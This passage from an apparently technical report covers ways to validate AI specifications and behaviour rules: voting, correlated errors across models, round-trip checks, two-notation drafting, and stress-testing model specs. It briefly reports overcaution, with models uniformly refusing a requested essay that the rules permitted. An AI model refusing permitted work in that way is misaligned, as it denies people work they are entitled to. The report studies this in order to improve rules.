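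The way a question is asked also affects the ruling. One TiCoder task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some people would also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. A proposed answer makes ruling easier but can influence the judge, so it helps to include some wrong proposals to see whether the judge rejects them.

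Simple questions get more consistent answers. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between human and model graders was about 20 percentage points higher with a yes-or-no scale than with a three-level one. Some of that difference arises because two options leave less room to disagree. A yes-or-no scale also can't record that an answer was partly right.

**People also change their minds.** Suppose the shop owner refused a refund for the worn boots but later approves one for a customer who wore the wrong jacket on a week's holiday. The owner may see a relevant difference, such as the customer having nothing else to wear, or may have made one of the rulings hastily. The easiest way to find out is to show the owner both cases together. If there is a relevant difference, the draft needs a new condition; otherwise, one ruling needs to change.

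A later ruling isn't automatically better. The owner may have learned something, or may just have given in to a persistent customer, so the record should include the old ruling and the reason for the change. Slipping some old cases into a later batch can show how often the owner reverses a ruling. If the owner reverses 3 of 20, a single disagreement with the draft is weak evidence that the draft is wrong.

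Some cases are too hard for the judge. The programmers in the TiCoder study couldn't reliably judge whole programs, but they did much better once they had ruled on a couple of small examples. The shop owner can't tell from an email whether a customer dropped the kettle, but a technician's report might settle it. Judges should also be able to answer "I don't know", because a wrong guess can eliminate the right draft.

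This works only if people can judge the smaller questions. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that their method may fail when users can't tell whether a test is right, and the same would apply to asking people with no legal training to judge a long legal analysis. Asking more people wouldn't help if they all missed the same mistake. It is better to count cases people can't judge as undecided than to drop them. If the owner can't decide 20 of the 200 requests and the draft matches the other 180 rulings, the draft could be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 10% of the sample.

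## Comparing independently drafted specifications

Human rulings take time, and some cases are too hard for people to judge. Without an oracle, one can still compare a draft with another produced separately, and accept it only if the two mean the same thing. A specification can go wrong in many ways, so two drafts with unrelated mistakes will rarely have the same meaning. However, this check misses correlated errors, because drafts that make the same mistake still agree.

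### Voting by meaning

In plurality voting, a model writes many drafts of one specification, a program groups the drafts that mean the same, and the largest group wins. If the drafts are formal, a solver can do the grouping. For two postconditions Q₁ and Q₂, it looks for an input x and an output y that one accepts and the other rejects:

Q₁(x, y) ≠ Q₂(x, y)

If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the drafts are equivalent. If it finds one, the pair is a concrete case on which they differ. The solver may also run out of time before determining whether the drafts are equivalent.

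Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, give an example where the vote goes wrong. The task is number 135 in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A function must return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such drop. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 drafts, and these were two of the meanings:

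| Meaning of the draft | Drafts | Outputs accepted for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| The output is −1, or it is the position of the last drop | 8 | −1 and 1 |
| The output is the position of the last drop, or −1 if there is no drop | 5 | 1 |

Counting from 0, the only drop is at position 1, so the second meaning is correct. The first is too loose because it always allows −1. The first still wins the vote, so a program that stops searching one position too early, and therefore returns −1 for this list, would pass.

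With more drafts, the wrong meaning would be even more likely to win a vote. If the model's true rates are 8/30 for the wrong meaning and 5/30 for the correct one, the correct meaning would outnumber the wrong one in about 16% of batches of 30 drafts, but in only about 0.3% of batches of 300. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but it reinforces a mistake that the model makes consistently. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) also found this reinforcement in models that check mathematical solutions.

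### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Engineers worried about correlated error long before language models existed. To make critical software more reliable, several teams can write the same program, and the system can use the output that most versions agree on. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million more.

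The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But they tended to fail together. If version i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail on the same test is

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇) is the chance that none fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. With the observed failure rates, this predicts about 126 such tests in a million. There were 1,255, and on two of them eight versions failed at once.

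One mistake that programmers shared was forgetting that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 180°, as well as if it is 0°. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused any of the shared mistakes they examined. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

Programs written separately by AI coding agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs in three programming languages. The agents used models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the failing programs computed the circle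 that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. But much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members shared a mistake.

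Using different models only partly reduces the problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) collected programs from twelve models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and 24% if all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The failures were also more alike on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, where a second opinion would be most useful.

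*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 older models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

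The evidence is mixed on whether better models will share fewer mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study failed in more distinctive ways. Even so, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between models can identify correct answers better than a model trained to score reasoning steps, as long as the models' errors differ enough.

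### Translating a draft back and forth

Round-trip checking compares a draft with a version that has been through plain language and back. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied it to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law:

1. A model turns the rule into a logical formula.
2. A separate call to the model, which sees only the formula, describes it in English.
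3. A third call, which sees only that description, writes a formula again.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

If the solver finds that the two formulas aren't equivalent, a model works out which translation failed first and repairs it. Two faithful formulas may use different names for the same thing, which would leave the solver unable to compare them, so Amrollahi and colleagues supplied a fixed vocabulary of almost 200 terms for both formulas to use.

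Without repair, between 45% and 67% of rules passed, depending on the area of law and whether Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 translated them. With up to three repairs, 79% to 86% passed. When GPT-5.2 translated and Claude did the diagnosis, the pass rate rose to 91% for traffic law and 95% for wildlife law.

However, passing a round-trip check is weak evidence that the first formula is right. If the formula leaves out a condition, an accurate description of it will too, and an accurate translation of that description will reproduce the faulty formula. The wrong draft for HumanEval/135 could pass in this way if its description were "return −1 or the position of the last drop" and the third step translated that literally. The check would expose the error only if the third step misread the description as "−1 if there is no drop". Round-trip checking therefore mostly catches formulas that a model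 can't translate consistently, and it can reject a correct formula because a later step went wrong.

Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare the original rules with their descriptions. It flagged a contradiction or an unrelated meaning for 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. This second check is noisy, but an omission in the formula should show up as a difference between the two texts. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses the same comparison for rules about who may open which files, and sends any rule that looks wrong to a person.

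The reliability of the comparison depends on the judge. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), judges based on Mistral and Phi models accepted more than 96% of correct translations into logic but rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of incorrect ones. Strict round-trip checks, by contrast, rejected almost everything.

### Drafting the tests separately

The second draft can be a set of test cases instead of a whole specification. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) had GPT-5 (the August 2025 version) write test cases from a requirement in plain English, without giving it any specification. Each test case is a small situation that the requirement either allows or forbids. The specifications to be tested were in Alloy, a language for describing things and the relations between them, such as who teaches which course.

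One requirement is "Only students can be enrolled in courses". A faulty specification instead requires every student to be enrolled in a course. GPT-5 wrote a test with an enrolled professor who isn't a student. The requirement forbids this case but the specification allows it, so the test exposes the error. Another faulty specification forbids professors from being enrolled in any course. It passed that test and the accompanying positive test. A person in this model can be both a professor and a student, so exposing the second error requires a test in which someone who is both is enrolled in a course.

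When the prompt included worked examples, 96% of GPT-5's tests were valid. Cunha and Macedo ran the tests on thousands of wrong specifications written by students. The tests missed an average of 38.1% of the wrong specifications with one allowed and one forbidden situation per requirement, and 6.4% with five of each. These figures exclude any requirement for which GPT-5 wrote an invalid test, and those requirements are probably the harder ones.

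Tests can catch drafts that are too strict or too loose, and a person can check a single test far more easily than a formula. But tests don't cover situations that nobody thought of, and they can contain the same misreading as the draft. In the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues", "colleagues" was intended to mean professors who teach a course together. In all three runs, GPT-5 took it to mean any other professor, a mistake many students had also made. If GPT-5 had also written the specification, its tests might well have missed the error.

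### Writing the draft in two notations

Dai and colleagues try to make a model's mistakes less alike by having it write the specification in two notations, which they call contrapuntal languages. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used specifications in three languages, but they considered the independence "syntactic only" because one person had written all of them. A language model could similarly write a draft in one notation and repeat it in another by swapping the symbols, so Dai and colleagues design the notations so that this can't work.

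It starts with ten drafts from the model in ordinary logic. A program treats each draft as a tree, cuts it into pieces, and turns each piece into a building block with gaps for other blocks. It does this twice, with different cuts. Here is how it might cut the wrong draft for HumanEval/135, where r is the output and "_" is a gap:

```
Draft:       r = -1 or (drop at r and no drop after r)

In Notation A, P(_) means "r = -1 or _", Q(_) means "drop at r and _", and R means "no drop after r". The draft becomes P(Q(R)).

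Notation B:  P(_)      means  r = -1 or _
             AND(_, _) means  _ and _
             D         means  drop at r
             R         means  no drop after r
             The draft becomes P(AND(D, R)).
```

In notation A, the draft is a chain of three blocks. In notation B, it has four blocks and branches after the first, so renaming the blocks can't make the two versions match.

The program must ensure that both notations can express each of the ten drafts and that no draft has the same shape in both. It must recheck the shapes whenever it adds a block. Suppose it adds N(_), meaning "_ and no drop after r", to notation B because another draft needs it. The draft above can now also be written as P(N(D)), a chain of three blocks with the same shape as P(Q(R)). The program would then discard N and use a solver to search for a different cut.

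The model then writes ten specifications in each notation from the task description. A program expands the blocks back into ordinary logic, and a solver compares the specifications across the two notations. The method accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one in the other notation.

Parts of the ten original drafts can be useful even if the drafts are wrong. For HumanEval/135, the drafts in both notations contained conditions that stop a specification from always allowing −1. The model used these conditions in both notations, and the solver matched the correct specifications.

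### What the two notations gain and cost

Dai and colleagues tested the method on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and on harder contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each method could use 30 responses per task. A specification counted as correct if it accepted all the right outputs in the tests and caught every mutant. The table shows the percentage of accepted specifications that were correct.

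| Tasks and model | No check | Round trip | Plurality vote | Two notations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 18.3 | 23.8 | 35.6 | 43.5 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash | 34.9 | 53.6 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 41.8 | 70.6 | 62.7 | 68.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 8.6 | 10.8 | 26.4 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash | 19.5 | 32.6 | 43.7 | 55.6 |
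| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 28.1 | 41.1 | 57.9 | 63.9 |

The two notations did best in five of the six rows. The paper's main gains, 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, are relative to the best other method in each row and averaged over the three models. In every row, at least 30% of accepted specifications fell short.

The method also leaves most tasks without a specification. It accepted one for 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, while plurality voting accepted one for 73.3% and 48.8%. Many of the extra specifications must be faulty, because only 39.2% and 13.0% of tasks had a correct one among the initial drafts. Plurality voting still seems to produce more correct specifications. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that, out of 100 HumanEval+ tasks, it would give about 24 correct specifications and 49 faulty ones, compared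 with about 15 of each for the two-notation method. The two-notation method is therefore better for somebody who can leave a task unresolved, while plurality voting is better for somebody who will review everything anyway and wants as many correct drafts as possible.

Some of the method's higher accuracy may come from skipping hard tasks. As the paper describes it, the plurality vote accepted the largest group however small it was. A vote that required, for example, half of the drafts to agree would also have skipped many hard tasks. But the design of the notations also seems to matter. When Dai and colleagues split the initial drafts at random and built one notation from each half, without the two conditions, the share of correct specifications fell by 15% in relative terms.

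The reduction in correlated error was modest. Among pairs of wrong specifications, the share with the same wrong meaning fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on HumanEval+ and from 10.1% to 5.7% on LiveCodeBench. The same model writes in both notations, working from the same drafts. In 38.9% of its 216 failures, the method accepted a wrong specification, mostly on tasks where none of the initial drafts was correct. In the rest, it accepted nothing, for example because the model misused a notation or the solver ran out of time. On average, the method used about 40% more tokens than plurality voting and two and a half times as many as round-trip checking.

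Disagreement between the notations can also reveal gaps in a task description. HumanEval task 154 is to determine whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but the description doesn't mention empty words. Of 22 usable drafts in ordinary logic, 13 required the answer "true" for an empty word and two required "false". All ten specifications in one of the new notations required "true", while eight of ten in the other required "false". Each notation alone would have suggested that the question was settled, but comparing them shows that someone still has to decide how to treat empty words.

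### Comparing drafts written in prose

No solver can prove that two behaviour specifications written in prose mean the same thing. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that an ambiguous sentence may not correspond to any one formal concept, so it may have no single correct translation into logic. Two drafts can still be compared by applying both to the same cases. Suppose one draft for a health assistant says "give the dose printed on the package", and another says "refer questions about doses to a pharmacist". A parent asking at night how much paracetamol to give a child would get a different answer under each, though the wording alone doesn't show how often this difference matters. A person then decides how the assistant should answer in that case.

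*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) combines both approaches for an airline's customer service agent. A model splits the written policy into numbered requirements and turns them into formal rules. As a check, each rule is translated back into English without reference to the original. The formal rules are then applied to real cases, and a language model that reads the original policy decides the same cases. Agreement on these cases shows that the rules match the model's reading of the policy, which may not be what the airline meant.

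Comparing drafts through cases can save a lot of human effort, because people only have to rule where the drafts differ. But if the only verdicts are "allow" and "refuse", two drafts that are both wrong about a case always agree. Suppose a shop has 10,000 refund requests, and each of two drafts gets 5% of them wrong:

| Mistakes | Requests where the drafts differ | Requests where both are wrong |
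|---|---|---|
| Independent | 950 | 25 |
| Half of each draft's mistakes shared | 500 | 250 |

The drafts with shared mistakes look better because they disagree less often, yet they contain ten times as many hidden errors. Having a person rule on a random sample of the cases where the drafts agree is therefore worthwhile. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly uses a small set of trusted labels to decide how to combine the verdicts of several model judges. It found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company, so adding a model from another company doesn't remove the need for a person to check a sample.

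Different starting material may do more for independence than a different model. One draft could come from the owner's instructions and another from past complaints and the decisions on them. One could be a list of rules and another a set of worked examples, which is the nearest equivalent in prose to using two notations. Dai and colleagues' results cover only formal logic, so whether a change of form would help here is a guess. (Having several models read the same rule is a different test, because it examines the rule's wording instead of comparing drafts.)

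If every draft starts from the same instructions, none of these methods reliably finds what the instructions leave out. The shop owner's instruction for the refund policy didn't mention gift cards. The original four drafts missed them, and forty drafts from ten models might have missed them too.

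## Finding gaps in behaviour rules by running models under them

The first draft of the shop's refund policy plainly allowed refunds on unopened gift cards. If the owner had asked several models to handle such a request under that draft, one might still have refused, because shops rarely refund gift cards. None of these models is a reference, so their answers can't show what the owner wants. But if their answers differ, the owner has a reason to look at the case.

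*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a similar discovery in a migration project. A faulty translation had already passed the team's checks, and the team noticed it only because a second model, which it was trying out to save money, gave a different result. For behaviour rules, the procedure is as follows:

1. A model writes situations in which two rules conflict or no rule seems to apply.
2. Several models answer each situation under the rules.
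3. A program measures how far the answers differ.
4. For the largest differences, models or people identify the clause that each answer follows or breaks.
5. The person responsible decides whether the rule needs to change.

In step 4, models can also judge whether an answer they didn't write complies. It helps to measure disagreement among the judges as well as among the answers, because models can answer differently under a rule that every judge reads the same way.

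### Forcing a choice between two values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three models write requests that are hard to answer without favouring one value over the other. They also made versions in which the user already favours one of the two values. In one of these, a user who is presenting to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

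Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. All twelve date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have overtaken them. For each request and each of its two values, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and then placed the real answers on that scale. If rᵢ(v) is model i's score for value v, the spread is the larger of the two standard deviations:

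D = max over v of SD(r₁(v), …, r₁₂(v))

Zhang and colleagues counted a spread of 1.5 or more as high. Six scores of 1 and six of 4, for example, have a spread of exactly 1.5, and any set of scores with a high spread includes two at least 3 points apart. Of about 300,000 distinct requests, more than 70,000 showed substantial differences across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec to find out whether such differences point to faults in the rules. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document and judged the answers, and the majority decided. If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. The table counts an answer as failing if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

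| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models comply | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High spread among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High spread among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When the requests were grouped more finely by spread, the share on which all five answers failed rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end. Spread is therefore useful for choosing which cases to read, but even at the high end at least one answer passed about 90% of the time. Some requests may also be hard, which would cause both disagreement and failures without any fault in the rules.

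Reading the cases turned up real problems. The Model Spec included instructions to assume the best of users and also to withhold dangerous information. When a request had both a plausible research use and a plausible harmful one, the judges could fault a model whether it answered or refused.

The judges often disagreed too. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because everything in it was accurate. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it less factual. The accuracy rule didn't specify whether an omission counts as a violation.

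### Three readings of a disagreement

A disagreement can mean that the rule is unclear, that a model failed to follow a clear rule, or that the rule's author left the choice open on purpose. Only an unclear rule needs rewriting. If a model failed to follow a clear rule, the model needs to change, and rewriting the rule may just make it longer. If the author wanted to leave room for judgement, removing that room makes the rule too strict.

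*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes when principles leave room for discretion. There is none if every relevant principle favours the same answer. If principles conflict, or none favours either answer, whoever applies them has to choose. Making principles more specific can remove conflicts but may also leave more cases that no principle covers. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that annotators in that research disagreed even where the principles all agreed, which looks more like misreading or ignoring the text than a fault in the text.

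Comparing the models' answers with the judges' verdicts helps to tell the readings apart:

| Models' answers | Judges' verdicts | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Differ | Judges split over the same answer | The rule is unclear |
| Differ | Judges agree that some answers comply and others don't | Some models failed to follow a clear rule |
| Differ | Judges agree that every answer complies | The rule leaves room on purpose, or it is too loose |
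| Differ | Judges agree that no answer complies | Two rules conflict, or every model failed |

This sorting is only preliminary. Running the same model on the same case several times shows how much of the difference is due to chance. Showing a model the relevant clause and asking again can show whether it had overlooked the rule.

Freedom left on purpose is the hardest to recognise. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed all of these answers, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the Model Spec lacked detail, though OpenAI may equally have meant to allow both kinds of answer. In Dang and colleagues' work on network standards, models often mistook intended freedom for an omission, so it makes sense to look for a clause that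 grants the freedom and then ask the person responsible to decide.

### Testing a developer's models against its own rules

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose in *SpecEval* that, at a minimum, a developer's model should follow the developer's published rules when the developer's own model is the judge. They call this three-way consistency because the rules, the answers and the verdicts all come from the same developer.

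One study split the published rules into statements, 46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google. Google's rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each statement, rated them, and used the ratings to search for better ones. The final test had 20 prompts per statement. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, are now well out of date.

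These scores can't be used to rank the developers, because each faced different rules and a different judge. They also don't show how often the models break the rules in ordinary use, since Ahmed and colleagues selected prompts to produce a mix of good and bad answers. A model could also misread a rule the same way when answering and when judging, and so wrongly pass its own answer. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three developers gave similar scores, so favouritism towards a developer's own model probably had little effect.

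One of OpenAI's statements shows why low scores need a closer look. It requires refusals to be short and free of preaching. In one example, every judge found that GPT-4.1 complied and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't. The rule was clear, but Anthropic and Google had never promised that their models would follow it.

The other statement requires the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice, with a disclaimer, and not to explain what the advice is for. Most models scored badly, and the judges failed several of them for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording, since CPR might prevent the harm. In this report's terms, the statement is too strict, and anyone who looked only at the scores would have tried to correct the models instead.

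OpenAI's test of its Model Spec could also help check the document's clarity. The grader receives the document and a short rubric for each case, although in theory the document should be enough. Guo and Wolfe note that the rubrics can be used to find where models already interpret the document as OpenAI intended without a rubric. If a grader's verdict changes when the rubric is removed, the clause being tested may need clearer wording. They leave this use for later work.

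### Rewriting a rule to narrow the spread

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure how differently readers apply a rule and then rewrite it to reduce the difference. Their readers are 12 copies of one model, each with a different method of interpretation from American law. One sticks to the ordinary meaning of the words, for example, and another follows the rule's purpose. If a share p of the readers find that an answer complies, the spread is the entropy

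H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. A vote of 8 to 4 gives 0.92.

A second model then rewrites the rule. In the more successful of two methods, training rewards it for

0.8 × (1 − average H) + 0.2 × (similarity to the original text)

One of the rules, adapted from an early constitution for Claude, was "Your response must discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment." The rewrite replaced "discourage and oppose" with "not promote or condone". On 5,000 real conversations, the average spread fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

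The next table uses invented cases and votes to show how a rewrite can have this effect. Each vote gives the number of readers who think the answer complies, followed by the number who think it doesn't.

| Answer | Original rule | Spread | Rewritten rule | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | 8–4 | 0.92 | 12–0 | 0 |
| A neutral summary of the Roman slave trade | 6–6 | 1 | 12–0 | 0 |
| An essay praising slavery | 0–12 | 0 | 0–12 | 0 |
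| The date of a slave revolt, without comment, for a user who has just praised slavery | 2–10 | 0.65 | 11–1 | 0.41 |

Readers disagree about the recipe because it doesn't oppose anything. A literal reader says it breaks the original rule, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose says the rule was never about recipes. The rewrite settles this sensibly, but in the last row it reverses the majority's verdict. Whether this repairs the rule depends on whether its author wanted the assistant to object to the user's remark. The average spread falls from 0.64 to 0.10 either way, so it doesn't show what the author wanted.

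He and colleagues asked seven people whether the real rewrite had kept the original meaning. On a scale from −1 (changed significantly) to 1 (mostly preserved), their average rating was 0.43. He and colleagues also warn that narrowing the spread doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent.

Their other method simply prompted a model for rewrites and kept the one with the lowest spread. It turned one rule, about minimising long-term risks for humanity, into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety. Readers can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, but the annotators gave this rewrite an average of −0.86. Rewarding similarity to the original text helps only somewhat, because deleting the word "not" changes very little text but reverses a rule. Testing each rewrite on cases the owner has already ruled on is a better safeguard.

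Another option is to leave the rule unchanged and tell its readers how to interpret it. He et al. tried this with five models as judges. For a rule against making assumptions about the user, telling the judges to follow the rule's purpose reduced the average spread from 0.59 to 0.40. For a rule about preferring human control, the same instruction made almost no difference.

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) kept a person in charge of rewriting the definitions that models at Cisco use to label conversations as harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime. When models from different developers label a conversation differently, a model traces the difference to a section of the definition and drafts a correction. A person accepts, changes or rejects the correction, and the models label the same conversations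 again. The harassment definition grew from a paragraph to more than 300 lines.

On conversations not used for the corrections, pairs of models using one-paragraph definitions disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000. With the long definitions, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on fewer than 3 per 1,000. The much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed about ten times as often. Since the larger models applied the same text consistently, most of the remaining disagreement probably came from a weak model failing to follow a clear rule.

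People found the long definitions harder to apply. On a separate set of conversations about non-violent crime, three models disagreed on the label for 84 of every 1,000, and three human annotators disagreed on 301. This makes validation harder, because somebody still has to check that the 300 lines match what the company wants.

### One rule at a time or all together

Readers may interpret a rule consistently when they see it alone, but interpret it differently as part of a longer document. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec. In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant says that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this reply broke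 the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and nearly all of those verdicts were more lenient in the full set. Liao and colleagues also compared one overall verdict on the full set with the result of judging every rule separately. The results differed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40% to 80% when there were 57.

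Some of that growth may be arithmetic. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time, and its errors are independent, 57 separate judgements will produce at least one false report in 1 − 0.99^57, or about 44%, of conversations. A more lenient verdict can also be right, because another rule may supply an exception. Training a judge to be consistent and rewriting the rules to make their interactions explicit each reduced the problem, which suggests that both the judges and the rules contribute to it. Anyone testing a draft should therefore include a run with the whole document, in the form models will use.

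### Searching the text for conflicts

Models' behaviour can mislead in both directions, as Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. Models may disagree because their developers trained them differently, or they may all resolve a contradiction in the same way, so that nobody notices it. Their tool, VeriSpec, examines the document directly:

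1. It splits the document into rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour, and attaches the relevant examples and exceptions.
2. It groups related rules that have the same level of authority. Conflicts between levels don't count, because the higher level wins.
3. A model looks for conflicts within each group. For each one, it must describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply and no answer can satisfy both, and show that the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict.

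VeriSpec extracted 405 rules from the August 2026 version of the Model Spec. Claude Opus 5 reported 13 conflicts over five passes, and two reviewers confirmed five. The run cost $55.62. Without the demands in step 3, the same model reported 221 conflicts, of which only three were real. When it received the whole document in a single prompt, it reported 16, and none was real. Models easily find passages that seem to conflict, but often miss the exception that reconciles them.

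In one confirmed case, a developer's program asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". Under one rule, the assistant should follow such instructions without comment when a program will use the output, but under another it should point out false premises. OpenAI's Model Spec team responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally.

At least one of the five conflicts is doubtful. A mother describes putting a child at risk and asks the assistant to say she isn't a bad mother. One rule permits polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery. The assistant can obey both by not reassuring her, because the first rule doesn't require reassurance. Xie and colleagues count two rules as conflicting only if no behaviour satisfies both, so this case doesn't meet their definition.

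VeriSpec looks only for rules that contradict each other, so it wouldn't have found the missing rule on gift cards. Running models on varied situations is more likely to expose that kind of gap.

### Why agreement doesn't show that a rule is right

Models that agree on a case may all have read the rule correctly, but the rule can still be wrong. For example, the rule "Refuse every refund" would produce almost perfect agreement. Models may also agree because they all misread the rule in the same way (a correlated error).

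Models sometimes agree for reasons that have little to do with the rule. All of the OpenAI models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The judges found that the refusals broke the Model Spec, which put no topic off limits and required models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The models probably agreed because of their training on factual accuracy. Either OpenAI wanted the essay and the models were wrong, or it didn't and the rule was too loose. A test that flagged only disagreement between models would have missed this case. As with principles drafted from past choices, running the models without the rule would show whether the rule made any difference.

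Even a single model can make an open question look settled. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge who asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word can mean changing how land looks or maintaining the plants on it, among other things. A model that answers with one meaning hides the others, and if several models choose the same one, the question looks even more settled. Asking each model for the strongest rival reading, and for a case where the two readings lead to different results, gives the owner a specific question to decide.

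## Checking general properties and simulated consequences

Some faults in a draft can be found without anyone deciding what should happen in a particular case. For example, if two rules contradict each other, at least one of them has to change, whichever one the owner prefers. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to manage its files and pay its bills, and a model has drafted the agent's permissions.

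### Can the agent obey all the rules at once?

The draft contains these two rules:

```
1. If a customer asks the company to delete their files,
   delete them within 24 hours.
2. Never delete files that a court has ordered the company to keep.
```

If a customer whose files are under a court order asks for their deletion, the agent has to break one of the rules. A solver can find this conflict once the rules are in formal logic, but it depends on the question. If someone asks whether the agent can ever obey both rules, the answer is yes, because most customers never ask for anything. The useful check is whether the agent has an acceptable action in every situation:

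for every situation s, there is an action a such that R₁(s, a) and R₂(s, a) are both true

The solver looks for a situation where no action satisfies every rule, and returns the case of the customer with the court order. The owner then decides which rule takes priority.

Rules that only forbid things always pass a consistency check, as long as doing nothing counts as an action, because an idle agent breaks none of them. Bad rules can pass too, such as "Delete any file that anyone asks you to delete."

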